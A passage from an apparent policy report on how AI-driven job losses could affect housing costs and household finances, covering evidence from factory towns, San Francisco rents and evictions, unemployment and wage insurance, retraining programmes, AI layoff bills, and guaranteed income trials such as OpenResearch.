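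If prices in an area with few factories grew by 8% a year, a $100,000 house there would be worth about $147,000 after five years. With growth 3.1 percentage points slower, it would be worth about $127,000, and with growth 4.6 points slower, about $118,000. These gaps in growth occurred during a national housing boom, so slower growth does not mean that prices fell.

The most likely reason is lower income. Factory workers were more likely to live in the cheapest third of homes, and wages in manufacturing areas fell behind most for people living in cheap homes. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 1% change in local wage income changes house prices by 0.77%. This is between the results for the two example cities in the earlier rule, although that rule is about rents and this study covers only single-family house sales.

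Feng and colleagues say that proving cause was not their main aim, and manufacturing areas differ from others in many ways. The average gap was also temporary. By 2015, home prices in areas with many factories had risen about as much since 2001 as prices elsewhere in the same part of the country, and only the cheapest homes were still behind.

### How falling house prices can cost more jobs

A fall in house prices can cause further job losses, because builders have less reason to build and homeowners who have become poorer spend less. Xu, Ma and Feenstra (2019), in *Magnification of the 'China Shock' Through the U.S. Housing Market*, measured both effects in places that faced competition from Chinese imports.

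In a comparison of places with more and less import competition, accounting for changes in house prices made the direct effect of imports on factory jobs 20% to 25% smaller, which suggests that part of the original effect came through housing. Virtually all of the job loss in construction came through housing. For factory and construction jobs together, imports directly explain 5.5% of the variation in employment between places, and their effect through housing explains another 1.1%. These percentages are shares of the differences between places, so they do not mean that housing caused a fifth of the job losses.

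The same three economists had made a stronger claim in 2017, arguing that Autor, Dorn and Hanson had partly mistaken the effects of a housing slump for the effects of imports, and so overstated the latter. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017), in *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu's Comment*, replied that imports had pushed house prices down, so holding house prices constant removes part of the effect their study set out to measure.

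To show this, they used data from other states to predict how much imports would have changed house prices in each place, then adjusted only for the remaining change in prices.

| Adjustment for house prices | Effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker on the employment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.84 |
| Only changes that imports do not explain | −0.82 |
| All changes | −0.33 |

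The original estimate barely changes unless the adjustment includes price falls that imports caused. In their later paper, Xu and colleagues treat housing as one way imports reduce employment, which is close to what Autor and colleagues had argued. They also use sudden breaks in local house prices, a method Autor and colleagues had criticised, but the result is similar without them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the American housing boom and bust helps explain why import competition reduced factory employment much less in Germany than in the United States. If AI eliminated many jobs in one city, a fall in house prices there could likewise put builders and shop workers out of work, even though AI could do few of their tasks.

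### What owners and local governments lose

Lower house prices help buyers but hurt owners. If a home is worth $150,000 and its owner owes $120,000 on the mortgage, a 10% fall in price removes $15,000, or half of what the owner would have left after selling. An owner who has also lost a job then has less money to live on or to pay for a move. Factory workers often own cheap homes, and Feng and colleagues found that the prices of those homes fell furthest behind, so the same families could lose both wages and wealth.

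Falling house prices can also reduce local government revenue, because many American towns and counties depend on property taxes. If homes lose 10% of their taxable value and the tax rate stays the same, the tax collected on them falls by 10%. Feler and Senses, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that places facing more import competition had larger falls in house prices, business activity and tax revenue. Spending on social welfare programmes and public housing also fell there.

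This seems to conflict with Notowidigdo, who found that benefit payments rise when a place loses jobs. The findings probably differ because the federal government pays for programmes such as SNAP, while a town has to pay for its own services from a shrinking tax base. A family that loses a wage may therefore get more federal help with food but wait longer for local housing.

### Places where automation raises house prices

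Automation can also make housing more expensive. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between robotics and housing prices*, found that one more robot per 10,000 workers raised house prices in Chinese cities by about 3%. Robots attracted skilled workers from elsewhere, who bid up prices. Land finance, through which Chinese local governments raise money from land, strengthened the effect. A government that relies on this income may gain by keeping land scarce.

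Robots also lowered house prices in neighbouring cities. Part of the 3% may reflect demand that moved from those cities, so it would be wrong to apply the figure to China as a whole. In the United States, by contrast, robots slowed population growth, especially among educated people. Automation's effect on local house prices seems to depend on whether it attracts well-paid workers or keeps them away.

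The economists Howard and Liebersohn argue that average rents rise when demand shifts towards cities that build few homes, because rents rise more in those cities than they fall in cities where supply adjusts easily. This is the reverse of the earlier remote-work example. The argument is weaker if the demand comes from a shrinking town. Its houses remain, so its rents might fall by as much as rents in the growing city rise, leaving the average unchanged. Even then, the tenants who save money would be different people from those who pay more.

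### Rents in San Francisco during the AI boom

San Francisco is the clearest current case of AI income raising housing costs. The June edition of Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) put the city's median rent at $3,446, up 16.9% from a year earlier. Over the same year, rents rose 0.8% in California and fell 1.5% nationally. By September, the annual increase in San Francisco had reached 26%, according to Mission Local (2026), and Mayor Daniel Lurie had declared a rent emergency.

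Estimates of the increase vary widely. Yardi Matrix's *San Francisco Multifamily Market Report* (2026) found that asking rents had risen by only 4.5% in a year. That figure covers the metropolitan area, so it probably includes suburbs where rents rose less, but it was still the largest increase among the 30 areas covered. Most of these figures are for homes on the market. Tenants who didn't move may have had much smaller increases, because the city limits rent rises in many occupied flats.

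Past technology booms raised rents in San Francisco by bringing in many workers. Egan (2026), in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery*, shows that this one began differently. Egan, the city's chief economist, compared the three most recent booms:

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in the Bay Area (2025 dollars) | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
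| Change in San Francisco's tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all San Francisco jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Egan attributes the lost tech jobs to staff cuts at older technology companies, probably in part because of AI, and to AI companies employing fewer people than earlier tech firms did. Employment started growing again in 2026. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) reports that tech employment was growing only modestly and that most of the past year's new jobs were in health care and tourism. Yet asking rents rose by 14% between March and July, and house prices were rising at double-digit annual rates while prices across the state fell.

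A fairly small number of well-paid people can push up house prices if few homes are available. Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) describes a house hunter who works in tech investment banking and arrived two minutes after a viewing opened to find ten people there. It also reports that tech companies are calling workers back to the office, so not all of the new demand comes from AI.

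National conditions cannot explain the surge in San Francisco rents. Carbonaro (2026), in *US rents rise for first time in more than three years*, reports that asking rents in the 50 largest metropolitan areas rose by 0.1% in the year to October, and attributes the rise mainly to higher mortgage rates, which keep people renting. A month later, Apartment List's national figure was 0.5%, according to McBride (2026), in *Asking Rents have Bottomed*. Apartment List points to the end of a construction boom. Nearby cities face the same mortgage rates as San Francisco, but their rents rose much less. CRE Daily's *San Francisco Rents Surge as National Averages Stabilize* gives annual increases for one-bedroom flats of 21.9% in San Francisco, 6.2% in Oakland and 2.6% in San Jose.

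### The dispute over causes

Egan blames both fast-growing demand and a housing supply that has long been slow to respond. A comparison with Austin, another centre of the technology industry, supports this. CoStar (2026) reports that in the year to January 2026, developers added 17,000 flats in Austin, where rents fell by 4.8%, and 1,600 in San Francisco, where rents rose by 6.3%. The comparison is imperfect because demand also differed, as San Francisco companies received about 60% of all American venture capital for AI between 2023 and 2025.

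Tenant groups and some academics put more weight on unequal pay, the city's dependence on one industry and the treatment of housing as an investment. They want the city to build more affordable housing and protect tenants better instead of relying on new market-rate homes. Alvarado (2026) sets out their case in *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*, a San Francisco Public Press article republished by La Vie Zine.

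These explanations can both be true, because unequal pay and reliance on technology firms affect demand for housing, while the shortage affects how far rents rise in response. Neither gives reason to expect supply to catch up soon. The Controller's Office found no sustained increase in housing permits by June 2026, and homes take years to build after the city approves them.

### Eviction notices

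San Francisco landlords filed 1,488 eviction notices in the year to February 2026, up 44% from 1,033 the year before, according to the city Rent Board's *2025-2026 Rent Board Annual Report on Eviction Notices* (2026). Notices for breaking the rental agreement rose by 119%, to 331, and those for causing a nuisance rose by 41%, to 405.

Landlords have a strong motive to replace long-standing tenants because they can charge any price for an empty flat, while the city limits rent increases for many existing tenants. If a tenant pays $2,400 for a flat that would now rent for $3,446, a new tenant would bring in another $1,046 a month. Pattison cites a cost of $3,500 for an eviction, which the extra rent would cover in less than four months. Pattison found that landlords often wait for late rent, but they have much less reason to do so in a boom.

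Ora Prochovnick of the Eviction Defense Collaborative, which represents tenants, told Alvarado that many nuisance cases are bogus. The increase in notices is consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because a count does not show whether the complaints were justified. Prochovnick also said that over 70% of evictions are for unpaid rent. The Rent Board's figures cannot show whether this is true, because landlords do not have to file notices for unpaid rent and only some do.

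The sheriff received an average of 84 orders a month to remove tenants in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 88 in 2024 and 76 in 2023 (Mission Local, 2025). Removals had not risen from their 2024 level by then, although the steepest rent increases came later. Annual eviction notices were also well below the 2,173 that The Frisc reported for 2016. But neither count includes tenants who accept money to leave. Meg Heisler of the Anti-Displacement Coalition says landlords pressure tenants into such deals, often for too little to rent another home in the city.

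### People caught between falling and rising rents

Evidence from factory towns and San Francisco suggests that rents should fall, or grow more slowly, where AI removes jobs, and rise where income from AI is concentrated. Either change could leave some people worse off.

Someone who loses a job in San Francisco has less income in a city where rents are rising. Some former employees of the city's older technology companies may already be in this position, since those companies have been cutting staff while AI companies attract money. Rising rents also affect people whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. Most of the city's recent job growth was in health care and tourism, and a nurse or hotel cleaner who moves there for a new job has to pay current asking rents.

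High rents can also stop people from moving to where the work is. If the higher earner in the example household found a job in San Francisco that paid $6,000 a month, twice the old wage, the median rent there would take 57% of it, and the other earner would have to give up the $1,800 job at home. The homeowner whose equity fell to $15,000 could sell, but that equity would cover only about four months' rent in San Francisco, before selling costs.

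The prediction depends on AI removing jobs from some places much more than others, as robots and imports did. Nearly every city has office work, so the losses might spread thinly across the country. No town would then lose enough income for its rents to fall noticeably, and people who lost their jobs would still owe about the same rent.

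## Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining

A laid-off worker needs money for rent right away and may later have to live on a lower wage. American unemployment insurance replaces part of the old wage for about six months. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, and retraining is meant to help laid-off workers get better jobs. The United States has tried both wage insurance and retraining, mainly for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

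### What unemployment insurance pays

States run unemployment insurance and set most of its rules. *How Well Insured are Job Losers?* (East and Simon, 2020) describes the common pattern. Workers must have lost their job through no fault of their own and earned enough during a base period, often four of the past five quarters. The benefit is usually a little less than half the old wage, up to a maximum that in 2019 ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $795 in Massachusetts, before any supplement for dependants. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, and workers can get another 13 or 20 weeks during recessions.

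Germany's insurance is more generous. It pays 60% of previous take-home pay, or 67% to parents, and a worker under 50 with two years of contributions can claim it for a year. After that, people with little income or savings can claim a separate benefit that also covers reasonable rent.

Some American politicians want higher benefits too. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft bill from four Democratic senators, would set a national minimum:

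Weekly benefit = 75% × earnings in the best quarter of the base period ÷ 13

States could still cap the benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The table applies each rule to the example household after it loses its $3,000 wage, again ignoring tax.

| Rule | Benefit per month | Monthly shortfall | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old wage | $1,500 | $800 | 26 weeks in most states |
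| Mississippi's 2019 maximum | $1,018 | $1,282 | 26 weeks |
| German rate without children | $1,800 | $500 | up to 12 months |
| Draft Senate bill | $2,250 | $50 | at least 26 weeks |

With $2,000 in savings, the household could keep up its spending for less than seven weeks in Mississippi and four months at the German rate. Under the draft bill, its benefits would run out long before its savings.

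### How much of the loss benefits replace

East and Simon used a government survey that followed households for several years between 1996 and 2013. They compared people's incomes before and after they lost a job because of a layoff, a business closure or a change of owner. Earnings fell by 49% to 66% in the first six months and were still 30% lower after two years.

Unemployment insurance was by far the largest source of public support. The share of people receiving it rose by about 40 percentage points, and it paid an average of $560 a month soon after the job loss, compared with $10 from SNAP. That average includes people who received nothing, so those who received benefits got roughly $1,400 a month.

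The poorest workers got the least help. Public programmes together replaced 21% of lost earnings for workers whose household income had been below the poverty line, compared with 26% to 28% for those with household incomes between one and five times the line. For a parent who had supported a family of four on $1,800 a month, 21% would be $378, less than a quarter of the example household's rent. East and Simon think this is probably because low-paid workers less often meet the requirements for past work and earnings, though they did not test this. The gap may be wider, because they left out people who had held their job for less than a year, about a third of all people who lost jobs.

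Grocery spending drops when these benefits stop, which suggests that they help pay for food. In 2020 Congress added $600 a week to them for about four months. With that supplement, the example household would have received about $4,100 a month in benefits, compared with the $3,000 wage it lost. The supplement was probably one reason why food insecurity did not rise that year, but stimulus payments and extra SNAP benefits arrived at around the same time, and their effects cannot be separated using the national rate alone.

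### Whether benefits keep people out of work

The main objection to generous benefits is that they lengthen unemployment, because people with some income can search less hard or turn down poor offers. Ganong and Noel saw job-finding rise in the last month of benefits, which gives this objection some support because it suggests that some people had been waiting to take a job.

If 19% of people found work each month, as before that rise, 28% would still be out of work after six months. At the last month's rate of 26%, 16% would be. By this rough calculation, benefits would keep about 12 in every 100 recipients out of work at six months who would otherwise have had a job. This is probably an overestimate, because it attributes the whole difference to benefits and assumes that people could have found work as easily in their first month as in their sixth.

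The harm from waiting also depends on how many jobs are open. When employers are hiring freely, someone who searches harder fills a vacancy sooner. If AI has reduced the number of openings, searching harder may mostly change who gets them. But long spells out of work can lower the wages people are later offered, so a benefit that encourages someone to wait may eventually harm that person.

### Who gets little or nothing

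Graduates who never found a first job cannot claim unemployment insurance, a serious gap if AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people. Graduates who did find work may not qualify either, because states commonly ignore the most recently completed quarter when they add up earnings. Someone who started a first job in July and lost it in early October would have no earnings that count. The draft Senate bill would make states consider that quarter, although a single quarter's pay might still be too little to qualify.

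The self-employed and gig workers generally have no cover either. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI loses income just as an employee would, but no employer has laid them off. The bill would create a "jobseeker's allowance" for such people, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

Ordinary unemployment benefits also stop when people find a new job, even if it pays less. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in their next job. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that very large job losses from AI would need other responses as well.

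### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between an old wage and a new, lower one. If the higher earner in the example household goes from earning $3,000 a month to $2,200, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $400 a month.

| Per month | Without wage insurance | With wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| New wage | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Wage insurance | $0 | $400 |
| Other earner's wage | $1,800 | $1,800 |
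| Spending | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Left over or short | −$100 | +$300 |

The payment also increases the incentive to take the job. A worker receiving $1,500 a month in unemployment benefits would gain $700 a month by taking the job without wage insurance and $1,100 with it.

A scheme of this kind ran in the United States as part of trade adjustment assistance, the federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) explain in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that it covered workers aged 50 or over. Those whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a total of $10,000. The example worker would receive $9,600 over two years. When the payments stopped, the household would again be $100 short each month. But if it had saved the $300 left over each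 month while the payments lasted, it could cover that shortfall for six years.

Hyman and colleagues measured the scheme's effects by comparing workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers who were just under 50. Their data covered 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose applications for trade assistance were refused, and subtracted that difference from the first.

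Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The gain came mainly from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people had settled for worse jobs. The scheme did not encourage them to move to new industries, which its supporters had hoped it would.

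Without the adjustment for disability insurance, the gain falls from $18,000 to about $10,000, according to a chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). The higher figure therefore depends on the refused workers being a fair comparison. Hyman and colleagues show that the two groups looked similar in the records, and a check at age 55, when only the disability rules differ, gave similar results in both groups.

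By their estimate, the scheme more than paid for itself, because people who returned to work sooner paid more tax and claimed less in unemployment benefits. That might not be true of a national scheme. Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment insurance claimants were eligible for this scheme, so they could get jobs sooner without greatly affecting anyone else's chances. If millions of people had wage insurance, they would compete with one another for the same jobs. Employers might also offer lower pay if they knew the government would make up half the difference.

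Similar schemes abroad did less well. Canada tested one that covered 75% of the earnings loss, but participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the effects were modest. In the American scheme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. A German scheme required people to apply before starting the new job, and few took part. These results suggest that whether wage insurance works can depend on minor rules, although both studies were too imprecise to show much about how schemes with better rules would perform.

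Private insurers sell little or none of this cover. Hyman and colleagues suggest that workers know more than insurers about how safe their jobs are, so the people most likely to claim would be the first to buy. AI could make this worse, since staff often know before outsiders do that their firm is testing software to do their work.

### Retraining

Trade adjustment assistance also paid for training and gave trainees extended unemployment benefits. Congress created the programme in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that experts thought it a failure for most of that time.

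The best-known evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012, seemed to confirm this view. After four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. However, many participants finished training during the Great Recession, when jobs were scarce, and four years may have been too short to see the full benefit.

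Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a more favourable result by following about 300,000 workers for longer. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved many more applications than others. Hyman used these differences as Collinson and colleagues used those between strict and lenient eviction judges.

Workers who got help with retraining gave up about $10,000 in income while training. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, retrained workers were also much more likely to change industry or move to another local labour market, which few displaced factory workers otherwise did.

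By the tenth year, workers who had trained no longer earned more per year than those who had not. Hyman found that the gains faded only in states where training was short, and thinks the skills people had learned went out of date. Courses for people displaced by AI could have the same problem, because AI may learn the new skills too.

The programme's total cost was about as large as the gain in earnings. Training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and the extended benefits cost another $15,000 a year. Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound because the data did not identify exactly who took up the training.

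A review of 97 evaluations of job training and similar programmes, which Hyman cites, concluded that training often appears ineffective at first but has positive effects later. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used records from Virginia to compare training with wage insurance and found that the two may have similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance has an advantage for older workers because it helps them earn a wage immediately.

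Households also need income while someone trains. Extended benefits of $15,000 a year, or $1,250 a month, would leave the example household $1,050 short each month. Its savings would run out less than two months into a two-year course. Someone in that position may have to take the first available job even if training would pay off over ten years.

The programme's largest failing was that it reached few people. Leibenluft notes that an estimated up to 2 million jobs were lost to Chinese imports in the 2000s, while the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006. Fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

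### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Coverage was low partly because workers had to show that trade had caused their job losses. Under the original rules, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and by 1980 officials were approving 81% of applications. In 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach, they approved fewer than 15%. The causes of layoffs cannot have changed that much in a year or two, so the decisions must have depended heavily on how officials interpreted the evidence.

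Investigators could demand confidential company records but still had to use a lot of judgement. If a factory faced new imports and installed new machines in the same year, and then laid off 100 people, nobody could say for certain which of them would have kept their jobs without the imports.

It would be harder to tell whether AI caused a job loss than whether imports did. Imports appear in trade statistics, while a company can start using AI through software it already owns. An insurer might lose customers, adopt an AI system to process claims and cut staff within a few months, and its managers might not know how many jobs each change had eliminated. If a company simply hires fewer graduates, there is no layoff to investigate and no identifiable person to compensate.

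Employers' explanations for their layoffs are a poor guide to AI's role in them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, 21% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They had cited it for 54,694 by the same point in 2025. Yet New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and no official notice cited it in the following year.

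The two results measure different things, since one covers the whole country and the other only layoffs large enough to require notice in one state. Employers may also answer differently because telling investors that AI will cut costs can make a company look efficient, while saying so on a government form invites questions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that New York's question is "only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether employers have to answer.

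The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed that the Department of Labor keep a list of occupations affected by automation and use it, together with information about the particular job loss, to decide who qualifies. This would be quicker than investigating every layoff from scratch, but a list based on exposure to AI would be very broad. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown since ChatGPT came out, so many people who lose jobs in them lose them for reasons other than AI.

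The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead calls for stronger support after any job loss, whatever the cause. This would cost more in total, but officials would not have to establish a cause and workers would not have to wait while they tried. Even with ordinary unemployment benefits, the example household would use up $1,600 of its $2,000 in savings during a 60-day wait for a decision.

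### Bills and laws on AI layoffs

Several American proposals would collect better information before changing any benefits. The best known is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs due to AI to the Department of Labor every quarter. According to MeriTalk, the reports would also cover retraining, new hiring and positions left unfilled because of AI. The data on unfilled positions would be especially useful, because they could record some of the jobs that disappear without a layoff. But the reports would still depend on employers' own judgement of the cause, which is also the weakness of New York's form.

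The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. House members from both parties introduced a version in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.

States have moved faster. California passed a law in September 2026 that will require employers, starting in July 2027, to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law does not change which employers have to give notice, so smaller layoffs will remain uncounted. A Connecticut law with a similar requirement took effect in October 2026. New York legislators have backed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI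 is affecting their workforce, and in August its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2026) counted six bills in Congress on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, and more have followed. Senator Mark Kelly introduced one in September that would create a federal trust fund for workers, funded by the companies that benefit most from AI. Robert Litan, a long-standing supporter of wage insurance, proposes "transition insurance" in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

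Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill, released in October 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to extend unemployment insurance. It would raise benefits to 75% of wages, provide the jobseeker's allowance, and create "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing a job to technological change. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that these people could receive up to 26 extra weeks of support, but says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate. Because eligibility for Transition Wages depends on why someone lost their job, the program could run into the same problems as trade adjustment assistance.

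The bill would also extend ordinary benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, more than twice the November 2026 rate of 4.0%. AI could eliminate many jobs without triggering that extension. If the 3.6 million job losses calculated earlier from Meng and Chen's figures all happened at once, and everyone affected became unemployed, the rate would rise to only about 6%.

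## Cash payments and taxes on AI

Regular cash payments that do not depend on why someone lacks a wage would avoid disputes over whether AI caused a particular layoff. They could also reach graduates who have never had a job and so cannot claim unemployment insurance. But paying everyone would be very expensive, and landlords might raise rents if all their tenants had more money.

### Kinds of cash payment

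A guaranteed income is regular cash without work requirements for a chosen group, such as poor parents in one city. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and shrinks as they earn more:

Payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

With a guarantee of $1,000 a month and a withdrawal rate of one third, someone with no earnings gets $1,000, someone earning $1,500 gets $500, and someone earning $3,000 gets nothing. Anyone earning more than that pays tax. A dividend from a public fund distributes the returns on government-owned assets, so its size depends on how those assets perform. Alaska has paid one from its oil wealth since 1982.

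A basic income and a negative income tax can leave people with the same money. Suppose one adult earns $6,000 a month and another earns nothing. A government could pay each of them $1,000 and tax the earner a third of their wage, which is $2,000. The earner ends up $1,000 worse off and the other adult $1,000 better off. Under the negative income tax above, the earner pays $1,000 and the other adult receives it. The basic income has a headline cost of $2,000 and the negative income tax $1,000, so comparing headline costs can mislead.

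A universal payment can help laid-off workers sooner than a negative income tax because it arrives every month without an application. Tax offices often learn what someone earned only after the year ends, so a worker laid off in March could wait many months for negative income tax payments to reflect the lost wages.

### The example household with $1,000 a month

A guaranteed income might send the example household one payment of $1,000 a month, while a universal basic income would pay each of its two adults.

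| Per month | While unemployment benefits last | After benefits end |
|---|---|---|
| No cash payment | −$800 | −$2,300 |
| One payment of $1,000 | +$200 | −$1,300 |
| Two payments of $1,000 | +$1,200 | −$300 |

One payment covers the household's monthly shortfall while benefits last, with $200 to spare. If the household saved that $200 each month for six months, its savings would grow from $2,000 to $3,200 by the time the benefits stopped. This would cover the $1,300 monthly shortfall that followed for about two and a half months. After that, its monthly income of $2,800 would still cover rent and food, with $300 left towards $1,600 of other bills.

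These figures assume the payment comes on top of existing benefits. Some supporters of a basic income would use it to replace those benefits, which would save money. If a single $1,000 payment replaced this household's $1,500 in unemployment benefits, the household would be $1,300 short from the first month.

### The OpenResearch trial

More than 150 guaranteed income programmes have run in the United States since 2018, with over 50,000 recipients, according to the news site The 19th (2024). OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the largest payments in any rigorous American trial of recent years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) reports how the payments affected people's work.

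The trial randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. They lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, in cities, suburbs and rural counties. All were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of no more than three times the poverty line in 2019. The average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40%. The organisers left out people in subsidised housing and those receiving disability insurance, because the cash could have made them lose those benefits.

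A companion paper led by Alexander Bartik covers spending. In the first results, from 2024, recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, including about $67 more on food and $52 more on rent. They were also more likely to move to another home and another neighbourhood, but Vivalt and colleagues found that they did not move to noticeably better job markets.

Food insecurity fell a lot in the first year, but the improvement did not last, according to a second companion paper, led by Sarah Miller. Stress and life satisfaction also improved only temporarily. Rising prices may be part of the reason. American consumer prices rose about 18% over the three years, so by the end the $1,000 bought about 15% less. But the recipients were still much better off than the comparison group, who faced the same prices, so inflation is unlikely to explain all the fading.

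The effects on work grew over time. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the other group's. The share working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so a $1,000 payment raised its total income by about $720.

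Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of jobs held by people who received cash payments, and could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. They also saw no clear effect on degrees or new businesses. Supporters often hope that recipients will use the time the payments free up to find a better job, train or start a business, but leisure time increased the most. Recipients may value that leisure, though it does not replace lost earnings.

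Periods without work lasted 7.8 months on average in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. For someone whose next job paid $3,000 a month, the extra 0.8 months would cost $2,400 in wages. The payments would total $8,600 over the 8.6 months without work, so a displaced worker with those averages would have $6,200 more after subtracting the lost wages.

The trial did not select people who had just lost a job. At the start, 58% of participants were employed and 32% had a disability, according to Pathways to Work, a federal database of evaluations. An office worker with a mortgage might respond differently. More than half of the participants were parents, but University of Chicago Urban Labs notes that the early findings do not cover benefits to children or other household members.

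OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. An AI company has reasons to want evidence that cash can make up for lost jobs. But the researchers registered their plans in advance, used separate grants for the analysis, and published results that disappointed many supporters of basic income.

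### Smaller payments in other trials

| Trial | Monthly payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 3 years | Moderate fall |
| Compton Pledge, California | about $450 | 2 years | Moderate fall in other income |
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | $333 | 6 years | None found among mothers |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 | under a year | None found |

Of the cash programs, Chelsea Eats is the most relevant to food. During the pandemic, the city chose families by lottery and gave them money on a card. Early card records showed that about three-quarters of the spending was at businesses that mainly sell food, such as supermarkets and restaurants. Families may not have bought that much extra food, since they could use the card for their usual groceries and put their wages toward rent.

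Vivalt and colleagues describe how recipients' spending in Compton fell moderately along with their other income, so it should not be assumed that every payment becomes extra money for rent or food. Baby's First Years ran the longest, and its researchers reported in 2025 that the money had not measurably improved children's development by age four. The trial was not testing whether families could pay their bills.

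The trials with smaller payments mostly found smaller effects on work, which suggests that the amount matters, but the trials also took place in different years and among different people. Chelsea's payments, for example, came when many workplaces were closed, so recipients had less choice about whether to work.

### What happens to rents when everyone is paid

A trial that pays 1,000 people across 19 counties does not change rents there. Each recipient can offer a landlord more money, while competing with neighbours who did not get the payment. If every tenant in a city got the same payment, they could all offer more for the same flats.

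If payments raise total income in a city by 10%, the earlier rule, with the same elasticities, predicts that rents will rise by roughly 10% where housing supply barely adjusts and 4% where it adjusts easily. The example household's two adults would receive $2,000, and its rent and utilities would cost at most $160 more. Landlords would capture the entire basic income, as is commonly claimed, only if the household's rent more than doubled, which is a much larger increase than this rule predicts.

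If taxes on a city's richer residents funded cash payments to its poorer ones, the city's total income might not rise. Poorer tenants would have more to spend on cheap flats, while richer residents would have less to spend on expensive homes. Rents could then rise most for the people the payments were meant to help.

The best test of whether cash payments raise prices comes from rural Kenya. Egger and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in a region of 653 villages, where a lottery decided which villages would receive the money. At its peak, the cash equaled more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output, but prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Each dollar of cash raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and households that received nothing also gained, because recipients spent money at local businesses.

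Shops and workshops in these villages probably had workers and equipment with spare capacity, so they could sell more without raising prices. They could also buy stock from elsewhere. A city cannot bring in flats from elsewhere or add many within a year, and its supply of land is fixed. The Kenyan recipients generally lived in their own thatched houses, so the study is weak evidence about places where most poor people rent. The payments were also temporary, and landlords have more reason to expect higher rents when tenants will receive extra money every month permanently.

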